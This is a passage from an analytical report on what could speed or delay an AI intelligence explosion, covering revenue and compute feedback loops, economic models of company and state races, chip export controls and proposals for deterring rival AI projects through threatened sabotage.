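Better AI earns more revenue, the revenue buys more compute, and the compute produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to the software loop described earlier. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of three effects add up to more than 1:

- better AI finds better algorithms, which make AI better still;
- better AI earns money that pays for larger training runs and more data;
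- better AI earns money that pays for more experiments and more AI researchers.

Revenue could therefore help sustain an acceleration that algorithms could not sustain alone. The rough calculation in the section on automation put the strength of the software loop at about 0.6, so spending would have to supply the other 0.4.

Figures in the same paper allow an equally rough estimate of the effect of larger training runs. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about 14 points a year. If better models caused all the growth in revenue, each point raised revenue by about 8%. Each 2.7-fold rise in training compute comes with 6.5 more points, and multiplying 6.5 by 0.08 gives a strength of about 0.5. That would take the total past 1 even before counting extra experiments.

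That result is probably too high. Some revenue growth comes from new customers for existing models, and the figure of 0.6 relies on staff reports that overstate how much AI helps. The calculation also assumes a company can buy more chips without raising their price. That was reasonable when frontier developers used a small part of the world's supply, but the 30% rise in rental prices suggests it no longer holds.

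The loop looks much weaker for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. Gains that small would not pay for several trillion dollars of chips a year.

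The economic loop is also slower than the software loop. A developer can start using a better algorithm within weeks, or after one training run of about three months. Revenue from a better model has to pay for data centres that take two years to build, so a company starting now could complete fewer than two rounds before 2030.

Companies can shorten the wait by borrowing against expected revenue, as Anthropic did. Borrowing also makes the loop fragile, because construction would slow if lenders lost confidence, even if AI kept improving. Anthropic may come to depend less on lenders. Its annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, more than the roughly $40 billion a year it was spending on compute by the third quarter.

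Companies can also rent chips that are already running. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. Such deals quickly give one developer more computing power but don't increase the world's total.

### What a slowdown would do to the date

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. They assume that time horizons depend on effective compute, and that the speed of algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025, which leads to a simple rule:

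future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon / past growth in compute)

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of time horizons halves too.

One test of part of the model used two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family vary in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in ability come mostly from compute. Models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale across a roughly 10,000-fold range, though it flattened slightly for the largest models.

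The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which stay close to the old trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. Under these projections, models reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. For an 80% time horizon of one month, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the end of 2027 is not delayed, one due at the end of 2028 arrives a year late, and one due at the end of 2030 arrives three years late. If each extra unit of compute also brings less improvement than the last, as the slight flattening suggests, the delay to a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

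The model assumes that extra research labour cannot speed up algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-driven explosion. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers contribute. In that version, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, but the version still includes no AI researchers.

Progress since 2025 has not followed the rule. Time horizons have grown faster than before, and extra training compute was apparently not the cause at Anthropic. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will rise from 12 hours in early 2026 to a month of working time by about mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The modelled dates are therefore already too late, although a slowdown could still delay any milestones not reached by then.

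The length of that delay depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. In the first section's example, compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, progress that had taken a year would take about 15 months. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, it would take about 18 months.

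If AI takes over all AI research in 2028, a slowdown that starts in 2029 comes too late to delay the start of an explosion, though it could still limit the experiments those AIs run. If full automation is still three years away at the earlier pace of progress when the slowdown starts, the slowdown delays it by 8 to 18 months.

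## Does competition between companies speed up development?

Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to go faster or take more risk than each would choose if the others held back. This pressure can affect how much of its computing power a company uses for research and how carefully it tests a model before using it. Researchers have studied the effect on risk much more than the effect on the speed of development. Racing can increase risk without speeding up development much, because a company that skips safety work may save very little time.

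### A race that rewards skimping

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus safety level is highest finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

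A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more ability matters and the less a team gains by skimping on safety.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and µ and e are both 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both face the same trade-off. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gains and losses balance at a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams. Here both teams choose 0.5, so the stronger team wins, with a 50% chance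 of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1). The teams choose 0.45 and 0.3, the stronger one wins again, and the chance of disaster is 55%. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one chooses a safety level of only 0.3, its lead divided by e, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If it chose 0.5, its score would be 0.4, and the weaker team could beat it by cutting its own safety level to 0.19.

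This race is more dangerous when the teams know their capabilities, because those capabilities are close. If they were 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the stronger team could choose a safety level of 0.8. But averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of ability (µ) | Risk if no one knows any capabilities | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows all of them |
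|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. But more teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With the importance of capability at µ = 8 and enmity at e = 1, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 1.6% with five. This is because only weak teams take chances in that situation, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

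In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers can now compare their released models on public benchmarks, so the last column probably fits them better. But the model has no dates, so it can show which team finishes first but not how many months a team saves by skimping on safety.

### How many months a race could save

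*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates dates, covering a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The calculation is therefore more about how fast an explosion runs than when one starts.

In one model, three companies each choose a fixed share of their compute to use for research. Another 5% goes to safety, customers get the rest, and total compute doubles every six months. When the companies race, they use 50% for research, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If they all followed the same rule, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would use 0.06% for research, the period would last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

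To explain the difference, Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) is enough. A racing company demands about 8.3 points, for three reasons:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, because profits are worth less if they come later.
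- Shared hazard adds 0.5 points, because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
- The contest adds 7.5 points, because a month's delay makes the company less likely to win the commercial prize.

The contest matters most on this measure, but shared hazard makes its effect larger. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, but removing it after shared hazard closes only 39%. The average is 65%, which falls to 44% if the race starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

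The 18 months are an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend 50% on research. The 69 months depend on another strong assumption, that companies care only about their position at the end and not about revenue along the way. If the common rule could delay the end by no more than a year, the period would last 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

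Smaller changes in research spending have little effect on the date. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% extends the period only from 18 to 22 months, partly because compute keeps growing. If only one company cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The rivals would then finish after about 20 months by Gan's formula, so the one company's cut delays the result by about two months.

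By the same formula, a company that moved its entire 5% safety share into research would bring the end forward by only about two weeks. The companies in this model speed up mostly by taking compute away from customers.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord leaves companies free to choose how much they spend on research, so the race still takes 18 months. Audits might lead them to spend more on safety. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But safer development would make speed less dangerous, so the companies would raise their research share to 75%. According to the formula, the race would then be safer but would take about 16 months instead of 18.

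That response is probably too strong, because companies in the model can take compute from customers without losing anything. Real companies need the revenue to pay for their chips. The model also doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

### When rivals would hold back

Companies that fear the same disaster might slow down without a government forcing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit and can change their development speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed below 1. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, is possible only when AI capabilities exceed the level that safety knowledge can handle.

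The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single hazard rate. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the hazard rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing, which means keeping their progress level with safety knowledge. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing no longer is. Between those values, either pacing or permanent racing can occur.

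With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. At a hazard of 0.9 and the discount rate in their example, two companies that start level would each earn about 16% more by pacing together than by racing. But if a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns about 1.5% less than if it had also raced. Each company's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

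Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises to 0.9, the range falls to between 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to sustain pacing. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety made companies race harder. The results differ partly because Gan's companies choose one research share for the whole period and can't respond when a rival changes speed. But even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader keeps racing if safety knowledge is already far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting for that knowledge to catch up.

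Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a company can hide its progress for six months, until it releases a model, and safety knowledge advances at half the full speed of AI development. If the company races in secret while its rival keeps pace with safety knowledge, it can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if companies can detect a rival's racing soon enough. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would help them detect it sooner.

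This seems to contradict the finding in *Racing to the precipice* that more information makes a race riskier, but the teams in that model choose their safety level only once. Learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk they take, because they can't respond later to what the rival does. Companies that can keep adjusting their speed can use information about rivals to detect cheating and respond to it.

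Fear of disaster may not slow companies at all if they cannot respond to each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a catastrophe does not affect when companies deploy, because every competitor suffers it no matter who causes it. The loss therefore appears in all their payoffs and cancels out when a company decides on timing.

### Does a third or fourth company matter?

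In Gan's main calculation, each additional company makes the others race harder until they have no more compute to move into research:

| Companies | Share of compute for research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

This calculation assumes that each new company adds to the industry's total compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead keeps the industry's total resources fixed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) The paper finds that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts them from safety to speed, which makes development faster and more dangerous.

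Once there are enough companies, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. She suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving the remaining ones more support, so that they have the resources for safety as well as speed. That could reduce the danger without delaying AGI, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more resources per company always bring AGI sooner.

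Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached a different conclusion. In Polborn's model, two rivals are the worst case and further rivals reduce recklessness, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner in a crowded race. The other companies in the model match the most reckless one, because the danger depends only on that company. A more careful company would give up its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

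In Polborn's model, adding a third company reduces recklessness only if the most reckless company values winning less than it fears a catastrophe. If it values winning more, the third company increases recklessness. The model also has no dates, so it can't show whether a less reckless race would be slower.

### How people behave in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when speed is risky. The 338 participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the risk of a setback if that player won or tied the race. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further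 round.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player reached it only by choosing the unsafe option every time. A player in the 60% group who chose it half the time had a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants often chose the unsafe option even at 90%. Their willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

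The clearest pattern came from a later, exploratory analysis. In the fullest statistical models, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 80% to 90% higher when their opponent had just made one. This suggests that people respond more to a rival's risk-taking than to the size of the risk.

The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After both players had chosen safely, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without players' first choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those ahead were no more cautious than those behind.

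The experiment provides little evidence on whether competition makes companies faster. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group without one. The unsafe option was also faster by design, whereas real safety work may take a company little time. The risk fell only on the player who took it, while an AI disaster could harm everyone. Companies might be more reckless than the participants for that reason, or more careful because they answer to boards, staff and regulators.

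### What companies have done

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The race models predict this behavior from a company that expects its rivals to continue. The change removed a possible delay, but there is no evidence that it brought any particular model forward. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training later that year, so competition does not prevent every delay.

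Competition has also affected what outsiders can learn from testing. If Anthropic was right that publishing METR's most informative evidence would have helped other developers, withholding it slowed them. It also made it harder for them to judge how fast Anthropic was moving, and Fudenberg and Koh expect restraint to break down when companies have difficulty judging each other's progress.

Company leaders seem to believe that competition makes them develop AI faster than they would like. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Such statements are easy to make, and they could also serve a company's interests, since rules that bind everyone would protect it from faster rivals.

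Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that race dynamics create pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. They also reproduce an index from summer 2025 in which no company scored above a D for its planning against existential risks. A race could explain these low grades, but so could corporate indifference to safety, which Grey and Segerie list as a separate cause of danger.

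### Ways competition could slow progress

Competing developers split the available chips. If two equally large developers pooled their compute, they could train a model on twice as much as either could alone. At the recent growth rate of training compute, they would reach a given size of training run about five months sooner. They would also stop duplicating each other's research.

Companies could avoid some of this waste without merging if they shared their results. But Gan calculates that if every company published its findings at once, research would slow to the pace of the common rule, because no company could get ahead. The calculation averages the companies' research efforts and leaves out the benefit of avoiding duplicated work. In practice, companies would also publish more slowly and less completely, so the first to make a discovery would still have a head start.

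On the other hand, a company without rivals might never have bought so many chips. Fernández Domingos and Han cite economic research that found competition encourages innovation up to a point, then discourages it (an inverted-U relationship). Nobody has shown where on that curve the AI industry lies, so it is uncertain whether a merger between leading developers would bring an intelligence explosion forward by several months or delay it.

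Customers can weaken the incentive to be first. A business that lets AI agents work on its own systems loses money when the agents fail, so it may prefer to wait for a more reliable model. In Gan's model, halving the advantage of arriving early cuts the research share from 50% to 8% and extends the period from 18 to about 29 months. But a product can be reliable in everyday use and still be dangerous, and customers have little reason to pay extra to protect other people.

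Legal liability could deal with part of that problem. Damages that only the responsible company has to pay would affect its decision about when to deploy, even though a loss that every company suffers equally may not. The damages would have to be large enough to matter compared with the commercial reward, and liability is of little use against a disaster that leaves nobody able to sue.

A single leader might also go fast, because it would still earn money sooner by improving its AI sooner, and it might think the danger is small. It would slow down for safety only if it expected to learn something useful in the extra time. In Gan's model, if safety research teaches companies nothing useful, they go at full speed even under a common rule, because waiting would only prolong their exposure to the danger.

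## Does rivalry between states speed it up or slow it down?

Governments can do things that companies cannot, such as opening public land to data centres, exempting developers from rules, keeping chips from a rival country or threatening to wreck its data centres. Most of these measures change which country is ahead, but fewer change when an intelligence explosion could first start anywhere.

### What governments add

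Public money matters less than private investment. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 0.4% of US GDP (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025), while the $730 billion of AI capital spending that Wall Street expected for 2026 is more than 2% of GDP. Military contracts are much smaller. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. China relies more on public money. In 2024, for example, it set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), but it is spreading that money over many years.

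Governments have more influence over energy, land and rules. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, called for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and power plants, and the use of federal land for both. If faster permits cut the construction time of a gigawatt-scale data centre from two years to 18 months, each planned site would open six months earlier, but compute would then grow at the same yearly rate as before. Developers waiting for memory chips or loans would gain less.

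President Donald Trump has also refused to slow AI down. In September 2026, within days of Amodei's call for a slower pace, he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he feared losing America's edge over China and thought winning would itself help with the risks. He accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI and said there would probably be no second place, according to Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*.

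These statements make a government-imposed delay less likely, but they don't speed up research by themselves. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged that a divided Congress was unlikely to pass major safety laws before a serious incident. The Democrats have since won both chambers, so that judgement may not hold. Trump also said that the United States was leading "by a lot". If so, his argument is weaker, because a country with a long lead can slow down somewhat and stay ahead.

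A national project would go much further. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a new Manhattan Project to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work). As Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, the government would use emergency powers to send chips to a desert compound staffed by top researchers.

A national project, like a merger between companies, could save time by pooling chips. Combining four equally large developers could save about ten months. But a secret project would lose many of its researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of researchers at most US AI companies, and that many other staff would struggle to get a security clearance. They also estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. That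 would mean six to ten years instead of two, a delay several times longer than the time saved by pooling chips.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Chinese government policy focuses mainly on using AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It set no comparable target for how capable the best Chinese model should be.

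Beijing's handling of foreign chips also suggests that it isn't rushing to build superintelligence. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, which restricts imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors. The H200 does about as many calculations per second as the H100, so those chips amount to roughly a third of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A government that expected to reach superintelligence within two years would probably have let the chips in.

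The same policy makes sense for a government that expects a longer race and wants chips that Washington cannot cut off. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, and was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Some Chinese companies state more ambitious goals than their government does. DeepSeek says it is trying to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as his company's ultimate goal in September 2025.

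China could also change its policy. Data centres and power plants built to apply AI can later be used for automated AI research, and China would have a strong reason to use them that way if American companies showed that it worked. Its present policy is therefore better evidence about the next year or two than about 2030.

Talk of a race between the United States and China can help to start one. If American officials believe that China is racing, they speed up. Chinese officials then see the United States speeding up and its president saying that only one country can win, which gives them a reason to speed up too. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the United States was on the wrong side of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The United States was actually ahead, but it went on to build hundreds more long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union later did the same. Talk of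 a race probably affects the leading AI companies less, because they would compete for customers even if nobody mentioned China.

### Chip export controls

Export controls limit how much computing power a rival country can buy. With fewer chips, its developers have to train smaller models, run fewer experiments and, once AI can do research, run fewer AI researchers.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, which is now two generations behind its best chips, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express reports that the conditions that followed in January capped sales to China at half the number of chips shipped to US customers, required the chips to pass testing in the United States, and imposed a 25% tariff.

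Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in its latest quarter, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. The US still bans sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested allowing sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones have replaced them.

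Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. This is one two-thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2. The rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media.

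Smuggling weakens the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The new rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that chips calculate their location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if they are in the wrong country. They accept that this would reduce smuggling but not end it.

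### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In late 2025 it estimated the lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download, at about three months. The two figures cover different models and periods, and neither includes models released since.

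A lag of seven months is short for a country whose chip industry is years behind. In the first section's example, where effective compute grows twelvefold a year, seven months equals a fourfold difference. Chinese developers can stay this close partly by training their models on the output of stronger ones.

The same lag would matter much more during an explosion. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, a country seven months behind has software about a third as good as the leader's. Chan and colleagues calculate that when the leader is progressing ten times as fast as today, a follower seven months behind on the same path would have software less than a sixtieth as good. This gives governments a reason to compete for leads that look unimportant now.

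People disagree about whether a shortage of chips holds China back or pushes it towards better algorithms, and both sides cite DeepSeek. The company trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with export rules, and designed its methods around the chips' weaknesses. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

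The answer depends on whether Chinese developers can make up for many missing chips with more researchers, human or automated. They can if the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is closer to the truth, but not if the lower one is.

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a different argument against the controls, that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. That may be true over a decade, but over the next two or three years it matters more that Chinese companies cannot yet make enough good chips themselves.

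### One country's delay and the world's date

Export controls can delay China without delaying the first intelligence explosion. If an American company is likely to cause one first, the date depends on American chips and algorithms, so a year's delay in China only lengthens the American lead by a year.

The controls could bring that date slightly forward. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no loss in total revenue, because many other customers are waiting for chips. The forecast loss is roughly a tenth of Nvidia's present annual sales. If the other customers got a tenth more chips, that would equal about five weeks of growth, since the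 computing power of new chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year.

Controls could delay the first explosion in a few less direct ways. American companies might take more time if their nearest foreign rival fell further behind, although they would still be competing with one another. Chinese developers also publish many of their methods, so if they discover less, developers everywhere have fewer ideas to copy. China has promised countermeasures against the November rule, and if it withheld materials that chipmakers need, it could slow the growth of compute for everyone.

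### Racing into a shared disaster

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, introduced in the section on companies, argues that fear of a catastrophe may not restrain governments. In its model, two states, such as the United States and China, each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, and a disaster hurts both equally. Safety research makes a disaster less likely over time, but each state expects its rival to deploy first if it waits.

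Suppose AGI costs 1 unit to build and is worth 4 to the winner. There is an 80% chance that it is safe, and each state would lose 20 in a disaster. A state that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1.8. If it lets its rival deploy, it can expect −0.2 × 20 = −4. It therefore deploys, although both states would be better off if neither did. The paper calls the range of prize values where this happens the "suicide region".

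The table uses the paper's formulas to show how valuable AGI has to be before deployment makes sense in three different comparisons.

| Cost of a disaster to each state | Deploying first beats letting the rival do it | Deploying first beats nobody deploying | Deploying benefits the two states combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 11.25 | 21.25 |

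The suicide region lies between the first two thresholds. A worse disaster widens the region because it raises the second threshold and leaves the first at 1.25.

Distrust gives a state more reason to hurry. Suppose a state thinks that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If a disaster counts as a loss of 20, the state would rather deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing, to stop the rival from deploying something more dangerous. In this version, greater fear of a disaster makes a state hurry more.

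Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. If the loser received 44% of it, neither state would rush to deploy until AGI was worth 11.25, which is also the point at which deployment benefits them both. A penalty only on the state that deploys would work too, but it would have to be twice each state's loss from a disaster. According to the paper, nobody could put up that much money in advance, and no authority could force a superpower to try.

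Better information about the rival helps only for a while. A state that knows its rival is years behind can be careful, but one that learns its rival is about to finish may rush to deploy an unsafe system. A limited disaster might not help either. If it only raised estimates of the damage, the first threshold would stay at 1.25. If it also cut the estimated chance of success from 80% to 50%, the threshold would rise only to 2.

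These results depend heavily on the assumption that the rival will go ahead. In the example, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, since its payoff would be −1.8 if it deployed alone and 0 if it waited. In a RAND study that the paper cites, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that cooperation can be stable if states choose before a race begins and the risk outweighs the advantage of being first. The suicide region is therefore better evidence that a race is hard to stop than that a race is inevitable. It also concerns the decision to deploy, so it can't show how many months rivalry takes off the research.

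### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that holds its fire can expect to survive. Hendrycks and colleagues want to recreate that situation for AI through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence. They argue that a state that succeeded would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI, and could dominate other states if it kept control.

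Unlike a shared disaster, sabotage hurts mainly the state that races. Suppose each state in the example above had to pay for its project and then had a 90% chance of losing it to an attack before deploying. Deploying first would then make sense only if AGI were worth at least 12.5, ten times the original threshold.

The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Insiders or hackers might then secretly sabotage its training runs, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would come next, then missile strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

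Mutual threats of sabotage could delay an explosion everywhere, whereas chip controls mainly delay one country. Spoiling a training run would set a developer back three months or more, and destroying a gigawatt-scale data centre would set it back about two years. If the threat alone were enough to deter both sides, neither would start an explosion, and ordinary uses of AI could continue. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a standoff to postpone superintelligence, though they don't intend it to last for decades. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising, but more likely to slow progress than to halt it permanently.

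Deterrence works only if states can detect a rival's attempt to start an intelligence explosion, and one driven by software would be hard to see from outside. It needs no new buildings, and a data centre running AIs that do research looks much like one serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that espionage is easy, since a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also suggest inspections by AI systems that would report only whether a site was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets.

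It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and no rival state treats that as a bid for dominance. A state that waited for full automation would have more than a year before progress became ten times as fast, according to Chan and colleagues' calculation, but the last four of the nine doublings would take only about three months. Attacking much earlier would mean attacking ordinary commercial research. Hendrycks and colleagues list the choice of thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

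An attack could also start a war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance on what each step of escalation means, and promising not to fortify the sites.

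Secret sabotage avoids some of that danger but makes a poor deterrent. Training runs often fail anyway, so a developer may not realise that anyone attacked it. The project then loses a few months, but its government doesn't learn that another attempt could also be sabotaged. A government that does expect an attack might stop, or it might spread its chips across hidden sites and try to finish first.

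## How much is spent on safety research, and does that change the timing?

A company or state in a race may cut safety research to go faster. The time it saves depends on how much it was spending. Frontier developers don't publish that figure, so outsiders have to estimate it from counts of papers, people and grants.

### Papers, people and money

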